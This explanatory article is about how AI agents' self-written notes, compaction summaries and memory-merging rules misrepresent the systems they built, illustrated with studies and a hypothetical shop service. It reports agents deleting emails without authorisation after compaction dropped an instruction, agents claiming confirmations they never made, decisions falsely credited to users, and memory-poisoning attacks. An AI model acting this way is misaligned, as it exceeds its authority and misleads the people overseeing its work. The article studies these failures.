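# How AI agents' own notes mislead them about the systems they have built and deployed

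## What are an agent's self-written notes, and why does it depend on them?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a command line or a web browser, over many steps. Programmers and companies use agents to write software, install it on servers and keep it working. Such a job can last for weeks, longer than any single session (one continuous run of the agent). When a session ends, the agent keeps only what somebody wrote down, so agents write notes to themselves about what they have built, where it runs and what is left to do. These self-written notes are often the only account an agent has of its earlier work.

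The notes are sometimes wrong. A summary can omit or alter a fact, one name can refer to two different programs, and an entry that was true when written can later become false. An agent that reads a false note has no memory of the events to check it against, and may well act as if the note were true.

### Why a session starts with nothing

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025) defines a model's context as the set of tokens, or word fragments, used to produce its output. The context window is the limit on how many tokens the context can hold. A session on Monday does not change the model's parameters, and its text is no longer in the context on Thursday. Thursday's session has information from Monday's only if a program adds it to the context as text.

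For many uses this does no harm. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of persistent memory and state, describes the usual agent as episodic, meaning that it receives a task, calls its tools, returns an answer and resets. The survey uses "always-on" only for agents whose behaviour depends on state from before the current task. Despite the name, such an agent spends most of its time asleep, as Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) explains. An event wakes it, and it does a piece of work, saves information about what happened and stops again. The continuity that a user sees comes from the saved information.

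A coding agent can need notes even when it can read the whole code repository (the program files and their history), because the code may not show what was decided. Leth (2026), in *Everything the model forgets between sessions*, gives a small example. Leth, a software developer, had banned a word from the interface of a food-journal app because it implied more certainty than the app could deliver, and had replaced it everywhere, but forgot to write the decision down. The code contained the new wording but no sign that the old word was banned, and a few weeks later an agent in a new session used the word again in new copy.

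Dolezal (2026), in *Turning Coding Sessions Into Shared Agent Memory*, counted such losses on a larger scale. In 107 coding sessions on one software project, agents kept working out the same 68 facts on different tasks. They discovered one build requirement in 59 sessions. Dolezal was writing for Dosu, a company that sells shared memory for agents, so the count also promotes its product. But Dolezal admits that Dosu's own saved notes contained wrong file paths and a claim whose citation did not support it.

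### One turn of the cycle

In a hypothetical example, a shop wants a fresh price report every morning, and an agent builds and maintains the service. The service has a code repository, a nightly job that should produce the report, and a database of prices.

1. On Monday the agent writes the report program. It adds a file to the repository that specifies a run at 02:00 each night, and it starts the program once by hand as a test. A correct report appears.
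2. The agent writes a note: "Price report is live. Nightly job runs at 02:00."
3. The session ends. The next session will not have the detail that the agent started the program by hand.
4. On Thursday the shop's manager complains that the report still shows Monday's prices. The message starts a new session, and the agent's software loads the note into the context before the agent does anything.
5. The agent acts on the note. With the schedule apparently settled, it looks for the fault in the database query and rewrites a query that was working.

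The real fault is that the agent never installed the schedule on the server. At the end of Thursday's session, it writes a note that it repaired the query, so the next session will load two false notes.

In step 3, the agent loses evidence as well as its train of thought. Even within a session, Anthropic offers a feature that clears old file reads and test results from the context but keeps memory notes. Its coding agent, Claude Code, also deletes old session transcripts after a set period but keeps the memory files, according to Anthropic's documentation. Both are sensible ways to save space, but they leave the agent with conclusions after the evidence for them is gone.

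### The kinds of record, and how much of each the agent sees

Memory files are the simplest kind of self-written note. Claude Code's version, "auto memory", is on by default in local sessions. It holds notes about the user, corrections from the user, ongoing work and decisions, and where to find information outside the project. The model chooses what to save and, according to Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026), has to do so "before it knows what's next".

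A progress log lists the steps an agent has finished and the steps that remain, so that a later session can continue the work. Ding and colleagues call this a task ledger and count it as persistent state, alongside permissions and credentials. Context management does not replace such records. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic found the context management in its agent software insufficient for work of unlimited length.

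Compaction produces a third kind of record, often without the agent choosing to write anything. When a long session is close to filling the context window, the software replaces the older history with a shorter summary. The Agentic AI Foundation's guide *Agent memory* warns that a mistaken conclusion can survive in the summary after its supporting material is gone.

People usually write the instruction files, such as `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`, that a coding agent reads at the start of every session. These files contain build commands, conventions and rules. AAIF points out that a convention that a project's maintainers have approved has a different status from something an agent inferred while working, and that storing both together can give the inference too much authority.

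Ordinary programs write state files without using a language model. For example, LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, saves checkpoints that record how far a workflow has got, so the workflow can resume after a crash or wait for a person's approval. Because no model writes these checkpoints, loose wording cannot distort them, but they can still go out of date.

An agent does not have all of this in its context when it starts. The table lists the loading rules for Claude Code, the agents in Microsoft's editor VS Code, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex. OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* describes the Codex rules.

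| Product and record | Usual writer | What the product loads at the start | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, `MEMORY.md` (the index of auto memory) | Agent | The first 200 lines or 25 KB, whichever comes first | Everything past the limit |
| Claude Code, topic files | Agent | Nothing | The whole file, until the agent opens it |
| Claude Code, main `CLAUDE.md` | People | The whole file | Any file over 4 MiB, entirely |
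| VS Code, Copilot Memory | Agent | Relevant facts and preferences | Entries that go unused for 28 days, which the service deletes |
| VS Code, older local user memory (ends February 2027) | Agent | The first 200 lines | The remaining lines |
| Codex, `AGENTS.md` files | People | Files up to a combined 32 KiB by default | Files past the limit |

Codex collects files from the top of the repository downwards, so when it reaches its limit, it drops the ones closest to the current work. Claude Code lets the agent save an index that is too long, but returns an error with an instruction to shorten it. If the agent doesn't, the end of the index is missing next time. After compaction, Claude Code rereads the main `CLAUDE.md` from disk, but an instruction that the user gave only in conversation can be lost.

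A false note matters more in the index, which is loaded, than in notes that are not. *Claude Code Memory*, a practitioner's guide, repeats a warning from Anthropic's memory research that a wrong note in the index goes into every session.

### Planned, coded, recorded and actual state

It is easy to run together four different things about a piece of software. The planned state is what somebody intends to build. The coded state is what the files in the repository specify. The recorded state is the content of the agent's notes, and the actual state is what is installed and running now. On Thursday, the price-report service looks like this:

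| Part of the service | Recorded state | Actual state | Source of record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report program | Version 1.0, on the shop's server | Version 1.0, on the shop's server | The server |
| Nightly job | Runs at 02:00 every night | **Does not run: the scheduler has no entry for it** | The server's scheduler |
| Price database | `shop_prices`, on the same server | `shop_prices`, on the same server | The database itself |

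The last column names the source of record, which is the place to look for the definitive answer. For the nightly job, that is the scheduler (the program on the server that starts other programs at set times), not the repository. The plan, the file in the repository and the note all give 02:00 as the run time. Although these three of the four states agree, the report is still three days old.

A citation to the code therefore can't establish what is running. Copilot Memory attaches such citations to the facts it stores about a repository, which is a good way to support claims about coding conventions. But the agent could accurately cite the schedule file in support of its note, and the note would still be false.

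Claude Code takes a different approach, which has changed recently. In June 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* still listed debugging insights and architecture notes among the things Claude saves. According to the November documentation, Claude skips whatever it can derive from the codebase. This removes many notes that could come to contradict the code. A larger share of the remaining notes are claims that the code cannot confirm, such as the state of ongoing work. The agent has to check those elsewhere or trust the note.

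In VS Code's older local system, the planning agent keeps its plan in a file that lasts only for the current conversation. Leth notes that after a couple of weeks, nobody can tell whether they put an item off on purpose or forgot it. A later session that finds no nightly job could mistake a postponed job for a forgotten one, or the reverse.

The note could also have ended up with the same wrong row in other ways. The agent might have seen a scheduler entry for some other program called "price report". Or it might have installed the job correctly, and a colleague removed it in the spring.

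### What exactly goes wrong

The failure occurs when an agent retrieves a note it wrote earlier and reads it correctly, but the note is wrong about the current state of the system, and the agent acts on it as if it were true.

Acting on an outdated note is different from failing to find one. If the entry about the nightly job had been on line 230 of `MEMORY.md`, Thursday's session would have started without it, and the agent might have checked the scheduler. It is also different from inventing an answer, because the agent can point to the line in the file. According to AAIF, a system can retrieve exactly what it stored and still act on information that is no longer current.

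*Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构*, an article for the Chinese news site DoNews (杨, 2026), describes a test by Anthropic in which Claude noted down the wrong position for a building while playing the video game *Pokémon Red*. The note repeatedly led Claude into the same trap on the map, and it went round in circles. It got through only after an offline process, which Anthropic calls "dreaming", compared the notes with the original session logs and rewrote the false one, a repair that depended on the logs still being available.

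The research literature has a name for a wider class of errors that includes this one. Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, model an agent as acting in an environment whose true state, *s*, it cannot observe directly. The agent keeps a belief state *b*, its working picture of the environment, and an external memory *m*. After each action *a*, with feedback *r* and a new observation *o*, it updates both:

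mₜ₊₁ = L_M(mₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁)

bₜ₊₁ = L_B(bₜ, mₜ₊₁, aₜ, rₜ, oₜ₊₁)

The true state *s* appears in neither line. It can reach the memory only through observations, so the agent cannot correct the memory about anything it does not observe. When a session ends, the belief state disappears and the memory stays, and the new session has to build its first belief state from *m* and the user's opening message. On Thursday, *m* contains a job that runs at 02:00, *s* contains an empty scheduler, and the agent has made no observation that would expose the difference.

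Lin and colleagues say a "memorization hallucination" occurs when an agent "implicitly assumes its memory to be accurate and reliable" without validating it, and so relies on outdated, fabricated or conflated memories. They distinguish memory retrieval hallucinations, in which the agent fetches irrelevant or non-existent memories, from memory update hallucinations, in which it wrongly changes or deletes entries. They trace these errors to flawed initial memory, poor retrieval, bad priorities when forgetting and merging memories, and inaccurate writing to memory.

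The definition fits the price-report case well, but the two types fit it less well. The agent retrieved the note correctly on Thursday. If a colleague had removed the job in the spring, the note would have been false because nobody updated it, rather than because someone changed it wrongly. "Hallucination" is also a slightly unfortunate word for an agent that accurately repeats what is in its file.

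Deliberate tampering is a separate problem. AAIF describes attacks in which a hostile web page or document causes an assistant to save a fabricated memory that affects later conversations. The note may look just like an honest mistake, but the remedy is largely to secure the memory by limiting who may write to it and which sources the agent may trust.

Tests of memory can easily miss an honest mistake. If a tester asks the agent when the nightly job runs, the answer "02:00" matches the note and earns a perfect score for recall. Ding and colleagues propose asking what kind of item is stored (evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or a commitment), where it came from, what permits it to influence an action, who may use it and for what, whether anyone can revise it, and whether its effects can be undone. Asking where Monday's note came from is enough to reveal the mistake, because the note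 does not record who saw the job run at 02:00, and nobody did. Ding and colleagues coded 435 works, which they offer as a map of the field and not a full census, and found that research focuses more on storing and retrieving such items than on governing or repairing them.

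## How does summarising work produce false records of it?

A working session can fill a context window with commands, program output and the model's own reasoning, but Monday's note about the price report was only two sentences long. The choice of what to include in those sentences can make the note false before anything on the server changes.

### How a long session becomes a short note

Compaction starts with a count. Waites (2026), in *The Agent That Doesn’t Know Itself*, describes an implementation that works in five steps:

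1. A supervising program watches how many tokens the agent is using. Past a threshold (150,000 in Waites's code), it pauses the agent.
2. It copies out the contents of the agent's context.
3. It sends them to a language model with an instruction to summarise.
4. It puts the summary where the history used to be.
5. It lets the agent continue.

Much depends on the instruction in step 3. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces two that are in use. Anthropic's is a general request to write down whatever would help, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc." The other, from the open-source coding agent Pi, has fixed headings. The model must sort the work into "Done", "In Progress" and "Blocked", list each key decision with a brief rationale, and keep every section concise. Pi's form has no field for how the model knows that something is done or for who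 made a decision.

The summarising model may also see less than the agent saw. Pi's default method, for example, withholds the agent's reasoning from it (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026, *Wait...what was I doing?*). *AutoCompact* (2026) notes that a trigger based on length can also go off in the middle of an unresolved stage, while the agent still needs the evidence. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes a case in which Codex is fixing a type error and reaches its limit just after it has chosen a fix and seen a test fail. If the summary leaves out the fix and the test output, the repair may stall.

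The agent writes an end-of-session note itself, usually while the session is still in its context. But like the summarising model, it has to guess what a later session will need.

### Five ways to get the price report wrong

The table shows five errors that could have entered the notes on the price report.

| Error | What happened in the session | What the note contains | What the next session does |
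|---|---|---|---|
| A completed step is dropped | The agent started the program once by hand, and a report appeared | "A correct report appeared" | Takes the report as proof that the schedule works |
| A hedge is dropped | "The job is probably deployed. I have not looked at the scheduler." | "The job is deployed" | Does not look at the scheduler either |
| A plan is recorded as a fact | A file in the repository specifies a run at 02:00 | "Nightly job runs at 02:00" | Looks for the fault elsewhere |
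| A guess is recorded as an observation | The agent suspects the database query | "Found the cause: the query returns old prices" | Rewrites a working query |
| A decision is credited to the wrong person | The agent leaves failure alerts off to save time | "The manager decided against alerts" | Leaves them off, even after a failure |

Omissions are the most common fault in summaries, according to the best measurement so far. For *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 200 tasks in web search, programming and office work that an agent had solved in all three of its runs. They stopped a successful run of each task partway through and had each of twelve models compress the history to about a tenth of its length. The agent then continued from the summary, with no more actions than the original run had needed. It finished 56.7% of the tasks on average across the twelve models, and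 68.5% with the best summariser, Claude Opus 5.

To see what had gone wrong, Chen and colleagues used a model to list the information each task still required, about 28 items per history, and look for it in the summaries. The summaries preserved 69.1% of the items, omitted 25.3% and distorted 5.6%, though the researchers checked only some of the model's labels by hand. Among the runs that failed, agents repeated finished work 18.2 percentage points more often when the summary had left out an important fact. In the shop, an agent might import the same price list twice.

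Leaving out one hedging word can make a summary present a guess as a fact. Chen and colleagues use the term "premature commitment" for a summary that presents an unresolved hypothesis as settled without new evidence. They found it in 56.7% of the failed runs that ended early and in 46.0% of those that ran out of actions. In one task, all twelve summaries kept the central fact, but the agent finished quickly or used up its actions depending on whether the summary also kept its status.

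The 5.6% excludes cases where the agent already held an unverified belief and the summary repeats it faithfully, because Chen and colleagues do not count these as distortions. This limit matters a good deal for deployed systems. Suppose that on Monday the agent wrongly believed that adding the schedule file was enough to start the nightly job. A note repeating that belief would be wrong, but it would not count as a distortion.

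Agents most easily mistake plans for facts when notes are written in clipped prose. In *Why your AI memory lies to you*, a developer recounts asking an assistant to deploy a new scheduled job. The assistant replied that it was deploying to a virtual server on Oracle Cloud, and the developer started writing code for that server, which did not exist. The assistant had taken it from a `CLAUDE.md` file, where a plan for the server and some related services included the words "Set up once, shared by 12 projects". The line does not make clear whether "Set up once" is an instruction or a report of finished work. Another memory file did mention a failure to register the server, but the assistant had not connected the two.

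The developer wrote that line, not the agent, so the case concerns an instruction file rather than a self-written note. The dates are also doubtful, because the post is from May 2026 but puts the conversation six months after a plan made in February. The ambiguity is still relevant to agents' own notes, because agents write them in the same clipped style.

*CompactionRL* (2026) describes related errors in summaries that models wrote themselves. Some presented a temporary debugging choice as the final solution. Others declared a task complete because the tests passed, although the program still violated an explicit requirement. In one example, a summary reported an old database failure as the current test status, even though a later test had passed, and the agent kept debugging a problem that no longer existed.

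### When a guess becomes a finding

Woolford and Suzuki could see how a guess came to be recorded as a finding because they could compare the summary with the complete session. A coding agent running Qwen3.8-27B had to stop Pi from adding stray line breaks and spaces to text copied from the terminal. The agent concluded in its reasoning that an extension could intercept Pi's copy function, and chose that approach. Compaction happened before it had written any of the code. Woolford and Suzuki continued the session from that point 35 times with Pi's default summary.

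In 26 of the 35 runs, the summary stated that the approach was impossible. The summarising model's input left out the reasoning in which the agent had concluded the opposite, so the investigation appeared to have no result, and the model made one up. Several agents then treated this conclusion as their own finding. One wrote "I confirmed earlier" about something it had never confirmed. Agents carried out the original plan in only 13 of the 35 runs, compared with all 15 runs in which the researchers switched compaction off.

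The false sentence may not explain the whole difference. In the Qwen runs, Woolford and Suzuki found no clear link between the summary's conclusion and the outcome, and several agents rejected a strongly negative summary after rereading the code. The pattern was stronger with a second model, GPT-6.1 Terra. All 20 of its summaries described the investigation as finished, 16 concluded that there was no supported way to do it, and none of the 20 runs kept to the plan. All these results come from a single session, and the researchers were comparing Pi's method with one of their own.

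A summarising program can also save a false answer permanently under a label that makes it look checked. In *Sonnet hallucinated. My agent stored it as fact*, the developer חן describes asking a personal agent about Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model. The agent's local model was timing out, so a Claude Sonnet model answered instead and said Mythos was folklore. A separate summarising program then extracted three versions of this denial from the conversation and saved each in a database under the category "fact", with "summary" as the source. Four days later, in a new session, the agent repeated the claim. When חן challenged the claim, the agent produced the stored rows.

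Here the summary described the conversation accurately, but the category presented a model's answer as fact. The case is one person's account and concerns a claim about the world, which a web search could have corrected. A claim about a private server has no such outside check. A commenter under the post reported a case closer to this second kind, in which two agents shared a memory and one began saving invented configurations to it. The comment has no further detail.

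### Whose decision was it?

In *The decision was mine, except I never made it*, Philip Ward (2026) describes reading an agent's reasoning while the agent worked and seeing a line like "Phil decided I need to do it this way." Ward had made no such decision and wanted the opposite. The agent had found the line in a shared document and couldn't tell where it came from. Ward believes an earlier agent wrote it, and recalls the same thing happening a few times.

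Ward's explanation is that models describe joint work in phrases like "we decided" and "you approved", so a choice the agent made alone can easily be recorded as the user's. Pi's summary form would not prevent this, because it records the decision and the reason but not who made it. An agent may well question a doubtful technical claim in its notes, but Ward's agents would not question a bad decision once it was attributed to the user.

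This too is one person's report. Ward never traced the origin of the line, so it could have come from a misreading by the later agent or a careless sentence by a person. Woolford and Suzuki cite a 2026 study by Wenhui Chu that offers some support. In that study, agents' own handover summaries introduced permissions that had no basis in the history, and false approvals led to unauthorised actions. In the price-report example, a false "the manager approved deleting the old tables" would be much worse than a false run time.

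### What happens to standing instructions

Summarising can also drop an instruction that the user really gave. Wang and colleagues tested this with what they call side constraints, which are instructions about how to do a task rather than what the task is. They wrote 15 constraints, three in each of five categories, and collected 50 histories of each of three kinds (everyday chats, sessions of a tool-using agent, and research sessions). Most histories were about 100,000 tokens long. They inserted each constraint into the first user message of every history, which gave 750 tests for each kind.

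They then ran several compactors. One kept only the five most recent turns. LLMLingua-2, a small model, deleted words it scored as dispensable. The rest were language models that wrote summaries. Of these, gpt-oss-120b used Anthropic's prompt in one setup and Pi's in another, while Qwen3-30B-A3B and Gemma-4-E4B used only Anthropic's. GPT-5.4-mini was tested separately on histories of 220,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 judged whether each compacted history still contained the instruction, and a person who labelled 50 of the cases blind agreed with it every time.

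On average, the compactors retained 17% of the instructions, but results varied widely. The two methods that do not write summaries kept essentially nothing, while GPT-5.4-mini ranged from 6.7% to 98%. Wang and colleagues also give lower averages over compactors for each kind of history, at 11.6% for tool-using sessions, 5.4% for research and 1.1% for chats. It is therefore safer to take the 17% as evidence that most instructions are lost than as a precise rate. The compactors are also well behind the best current models. Still, instructions that had not been artificially inserted were lost too. No compactor kept more than 28.6% of 126 constraints that already occurred in real programming tasks.

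Wang and colleagues also showed that losing an instruction during compaction can lead an agent to act against it. They asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it, "don't act until I tell you to." Before compaction, it deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, a scripted message asked it to carry on, without authorising any deletion, and it deleted emails in 30 of the sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had left out the instruction.

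Some notes about deployed systems are standing instructions, such as "do not restart the database during shop hours", and the result applies directly to them. The percentage should not be carried over to facts, because both prompts explicitly ask for the state of the work, and a fact that the task depends on is more likely to survive than an instruction unrelated to the surrounding text. The 69.1% that Chen and colleagues found for needed information, with different models and shorter histories, fits that expectation. Wang and colleagues also judged only whether an instruction was present, so their test could not detect errors such as "probably deployed" becoming "deployed".

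### Summaries of summaries

A long task goes through compaction many times, and each new summary draws on the last one. Suppose the first summary of the price-report work contains "schedule file added, job not yet installed". This could become "nightly job set up" in the next summary and "nightly job runs at 02:00" in the one after, through revisions that each look minor.

Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, call this semantic drift. Their illustration is a user who likes mildly spicy food, whom successive summaries turn into someone who loves very spicy food, until the agent suggests ghost pepper wings. The paper proposes a framework called SSGM (Stability and Safety-Governed Memory), which includes a measure of drift after *T* updates:

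δ(M_T, K) = 1 − sim(E(M_T), E(K))

*M_T* is the current memory and *K* is the true record. *E* is an embedding model, which converts a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. *sim* is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. If the vectors for the memory and the true record point the same way, the cosine is 1 and the drift is 0.

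Lam and colleagues argue that if each update adds at most an error ε, the total error after *T* updates is at most *T* × ε. If the system corrects the memory against the original log every *N* updates, new error can build up over only *N* updates, on top of whatever error the last correction left. This is a mathematical argument without experimental evidence, and it gives an upper limit on the error rather than a prediction of it.

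The sum works if ε is the increase in distance from the truth, but not if ε is the distance between one summary and the next, which is easier to check. Suppose ten updates each turn the vector by 5 degrees in the same direction. Each summary differs from the previous one by only 0.004, but after ten updates the angle is 50 degrees and the drift is 0.36, nearly ten times the sum of the steps. A program that compared each summary only with the previous one could pass all ten.

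Embedding distance can show that a memory has changed subject or lost most of its content, but it is poor at detecting the errors in the price-report table. "The nightly job runs" and "the nightly job does not run" share a subject and nearly all their words, so their vectors may lie close together. The same is true of 02:00 and 20:00. If *M_T* is a file of two hundred lines, one false line will barely move the vector. A short, accurate summary could even score worse than a long one with a crucial mistake.

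The true record *K* is also a problem. Lam and colleagues suggest replacing it with an unalterable log of raw observations. But the agent never looked at the scheduler on Monday, so the log contains no observation that contradicts the note. The log can still preserve evidence. Jarmak (2026) points out in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that once a rewrite has removed something from a record, later rewrites cannot restore it unless a separate copy of the source exists. Without such a copy, even a better summariser could not recover "not yet installed" after it had been dropped.

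### Can the agent tell that it is reading a summary?

Waites tested the compaction program with the threshold set to zero, so that a single message triggered it. According to the log, the program reduced 3,404 tokens to 541. Waites then asked the agent whether it had experienced compaction. The agent said no, but it correctly explained what compaction was and confirmed that its context contained a summary. When Waites asked how the summary had got there, the agent replied that the system had provided it at the start of the conversation, as a "briefing or recap".

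The mistake is understandable because compaction happens between turns, and afterwards the context begins with the summary. The agent has no record of its context without a summary to compare this with. When Waites added one line to the context giving the number of compactions so far, the same model answered correctly.

This was a demonstration with one agent, and many products already provide such a notice. Pi, for example, announces every compaction. In Woolford and Suzuki's experiment, 31 of the 35 agents with Pi's default summary mentioned compaction or treated the earlier work as something reported to them, but they still tended to accept the summary's verdict on the copy function. Twelve checked a particular claim, almost always one about trailing spaces that they could settle with a quick test. Knowing that the whole summary was second-hand did not lead them to track where each claim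 had come from.

### Are notes worse when the context is nearly full?

*The Agent That Reads Its Own Diary* (2026), a field report from a two-person Japanese calligraphy business with about a dozen AI agents, suggests that long sessions lead to bad notes. The agents' sessions often pass 300,000 tokens, so the agent writing the closing note has a heavily loaded context, and its judgement of what matters may already have deteriorated. The next session then takes that note as its model. The business calls this a working theory, not a measurement. The report also gives the main objection, that only the agent at the end of a session has been through all of it.

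Wang and colleagues' results give little support to the idea that a full context in itself harms a summary. In the tool-using sessions, retention reached about 90% when the history was 10,000 tokens long and fell as the history grew to 100,000. But the summaries stayed roughly the same length, so the longer histories had to lose far more, and the instruction, in the first message, was further from the summarising prompt at the end. When the researchers put the instruction in the last message instead, retention was no better with a history of 50,000 tokens than with one of 100,000. If a full context were harmful in itself, the shorter history should have helped there too.

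Chen and colleagues let the summary grow with the history and found practically no correlation between the history's length and later success within each type of task. One search history of 145 rounds led to success in about 92% of continuations, while another of seven rounds led to none. But their histories were much shorter than those at the calligraphy business. Even those from the late-stage office tasks averaged only 90,000 tokens.

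Woolford and Suzuki's runs with an uncompacted agent are evidence for the objection. The agent had more history to work with than the summarising model did, nearly enough to fill the usual window of 176,128 tokens, yet it still followed its plan in all 15 runs, with its reasons intact. However, the researchers had enlarged the window for those runs and did not ask the agent to write a note.

So the losses seem to depend less on how full the context is than on how much the summary must compress the history, where a fact sits in that history, and what is missing from the summariser's input. The evidence for this is weak above 100,000 tokens, where the theory is supposed to apply. A fair test would pad the same session with different amounts of irrelevant text, ask the same agent for a note of fixed length each time, and count the false statements.

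## How do shared names make an agent mistake one system for another?

An accurate note can mislead an agent that applies it to the wrong system. If two servers each have a job called "report", the note "The report job ran at 06:00 without errors" may describe only one of them.

### Two jobs called "report"

Suppose the shop has two servers. The web server should produce the nightly price report, and the warehouse server sends a stock count every Monday. Different people set up the two jobs, and each named theirs `report`.

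| | Web server | Warehouse server |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the job | `report` | `report` |
| Output | Price report | Stock count |
| Intended schedule | 02:00 every night | 06:00 every Monday |
| Actual state | Not installed | Running |

A memory that stores facts under names can make a false merge, putting two things under one entry. The entry for `report` might then describe a price report that runs on the warehouse's schedule and has a history of successful runs. An agent investigating Thursday's old prices would read that entry and conclude that the job is healthy.

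In a false split, an agent's notes have two entries for the same thing. For example, the agent calls the price job `report` in one session and "nightly price job" in another. When it moves the run to 04:00 in a later session, it updates only one entry, and the other still lists 02:00. The agent might also look under one name, find no record that the job was installed, and install it a second time.

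Deng and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Stale, Misattributed, or Late*, study an update rule that several memory systems use and that makes the difference between the two errors clear. The memory stores each fact with a key, such as "`report`, run time", and an interval [*a*, *b*) during which it treats the fact as active. When a new fact *f′* arrives at time *u* with the same key as an older fact *f*, the memory sets:

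b(f) = u, a(f′) = u, b(f′) = ∞

The old fact stops being active when the new one starts. If the memory applies updates one at a time, each key has at most one active value, but that value can still be wrong. In a false merge, "06:00 every Monday" arrives from the warehouse under the shared key and replaces "02:00 every night", so the price job's run time disappears from the active notes. In a false split, the two run times have different keys, so neither replaces the other and an agent may see both.

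Deng and Sinchaisri deliberately added each error to a test memory. When the rate of false splits (which they call missed merges) was 20%, an outdated value was retrieved for 37% of requests. With false merges at the same rate, the current value was missing for 22.5% of requests. The splits affected more requests, but an agent that sees two run times has a reason to check, and after a false merge it sees only one.

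A program that recognises more matches can produce a worse memory. Deng and Sinchaisri compared a simple rule for assigning keys with four small language models. The rule failed to assign 245 keys but never assigned a wrong one. The models missed 5 to 25 but filed 13 to 93 messages under the wrong key, often confusing a meeting's room with the meeting itself. With the rule, 78% of requests retrieved the current fact and no wrong one, compared with 56% to 64% with the models. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, so a current frontier model might do better.

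### How does a memory decide that two mentions are the same thing?

The simplest way to decide whether two entries refer to the same thing is to check whether their names match. *H-MEM* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) first cleans up the names by standardising the text, reducing words to their dictionary forms, and comparing shared words and similar spellings. If the resulting name exactly matches an existing entry and the types are compatible, the memory merges the two. Otherwise it creates a new entry.

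The type check would keep a job called `report` separate from a person or company with the same name. It would not help with the shop's two jobs, which share both a name and a type. "Nightly price job" has no word in common with `report`, so it would probably get its own entry. The same rule could therefore produce both a false merge and a false split.

Fuzzy matching, which accepts similar names, makes an agent less likely to mistake one system for two but more likely to mistake two systems for one. A rule loose enough to join `price-report` with `pricing_report` may also join `report-web1` with `report-web2`, which differ by one character but are probably separate on purpose. A list of aliases can connect names already known to refer to the same system, for example by recording that "nightly price job" means `report`. But somebody has to keep the list up to date, and in this case the alias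 points to two jobs.

Context can separate things that names cannot. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *ContextFact*, use it in three steps:

1. After each session, a model writes an entry for each person, project or object, with a name and a short description.
2. The memory searches for existing entries with similar names and descriptions, and a model decides whether the new entry refers to one of them.
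3. After all the sessions, a model rereads the original dialogue behind each group of related entries, and may merge or separate them.

The third step exists because the second can miss valid matches and combine distinct things, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. For the shop, the descriptions "produces the price report" and "sends the stock count" would be enough to tell the jobs apart. If both descriptions read "scheduled job that produces the report", the model has to reread the session to decide, which helps only if somebody mentioned the server there. The model also reviews entries in groups by topic, so it may never review two entries for the same job together if one is filed under pricing and the other under server maintenance.

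*Beyond the Timeline* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) deals with the same problem for objects in long videos. If one red mug holds coffee and a different red mug goes into the dishwasher, a memory made of descriptions doesn't show whether they are the same mug. The paper's system does not match two objects that appear separately in the same frames, which is evidence that a name can't supply. The equivalent for jobs would be a list of what both schedulers are running at the same moment.

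Another approach is to link similar names but never merge their entries. *DISCERN* (Ahuja, Tanov and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory for sales agents that does this. The strength of a link is 0.6 times the overlap in words plus 0.4 times the similarity of the names' embeddings. Two invented companies, "Zephyron Cloud Solutions" and "Zephyron Cloud Systems", share two of their four distinct words, so the overlap is 0.5 and adds 0.3 to the link's strength. When somebody asks about "Zephyron" and both companies remain possible, the agent should ask which one they mean.

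On 15 questions where asking was the right response, DISCERN got 12 right (80%), and none of eight other systems got more than 6 (40%). On 71 questions that tested whether facts about a similar company leaked into the answer, DISCERN scored 81.7%, while an agent that searched the unmerged records several times scored 90.1%. Keeping the entries separate is evidently not enough to stop an agent from mixing them up.

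Ahuja and colleagues regard an extra entry as the safe error, because the agent can inspect it and rule it out, while a merge destroys the distinction between entries. That is reasonable for answering questions, but less reassuring when the agent can install software, since an agent that finds only the emptier of two entries may repeat work. A merge also doesn't have to destroy anything. In *MELD* (2026), a protocol for combining several agents' memories, a merge adds a link and keeps both original claims, so an error is easy to correct once somebody notices it. The measured rate of false merges was 1.3%, but the protocol cannot detect a silent error by itself.

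None of these rules helps if the agent confuses two things before it writes the note. *Phantom Merge* (Zhu, Guo and Dong, 2026) measured how often, within a single run, agents chose one item and then described it with details that the evidence for that item did not support. This happened in 0.4% to 54.1% of runs, depending on the model and the task. The highest rate came from Qwen3-32B on telecom customer service, where every such claim used a value that belonged to something else in the run. The study did not involve notes, but an agent that wrote one after such a run could easily save the mistake.

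### What did ambiguous names do in an experiment?

In their main test, Deng and Sinchaisri studied an assistant's memory of people and projects. They generated five sets of messages. Each set included 1,000 unrelated messages and 160 facts that could change up to four times, such as the time of a meeting with a colleague. They gave the memory unfinished sentences like "the standup with Alex is at" and examined the stored facts it would put into the model's prompt, before the model wrote anything.

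Some colleagues shared a first name, which made 223 of the 1,200 requests ambiguous. For 145 of those (65%), the memory supplied a fact about the wrong person. In 94 of the 145 cases the correct fact came first, so a model could still have answered correctly. Removing outdated facts did not fix this, because a fact about the wrong person, such as another Alex's meeting time, could also be current.

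The researchers then added a rule for choosing between people with the same name. Each candidate *e* gets a score ψ(e) with three parts: 1 if *e* is in the current conversation, up to 1 for how closely the memory associates *e* with the people who are, and up to 0.25 for how recently *e* came up. The rule converts the scores into probabilities:

π(e) = exp(ψ(e) / 0.5) / Σ exp(ψ(e′) / 0.5)

The sum runs over all the candidates. If only one of two Alexes is in the conversation and they are equal on the other two parts, that one gets a probability of about 88%. The memory keeps facts about the most probable candidate and drops those about the others.

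The scoring rule reduced the share of all requests that brought up the wrong person from 12.1% to 3.2%. A filter that kept only facts about people in the conversation reduced it to zero. But when the request was about somebody outside the conversation, the filter found the right fact only 2% of the time, compared with 98.5% for the scoring rule.

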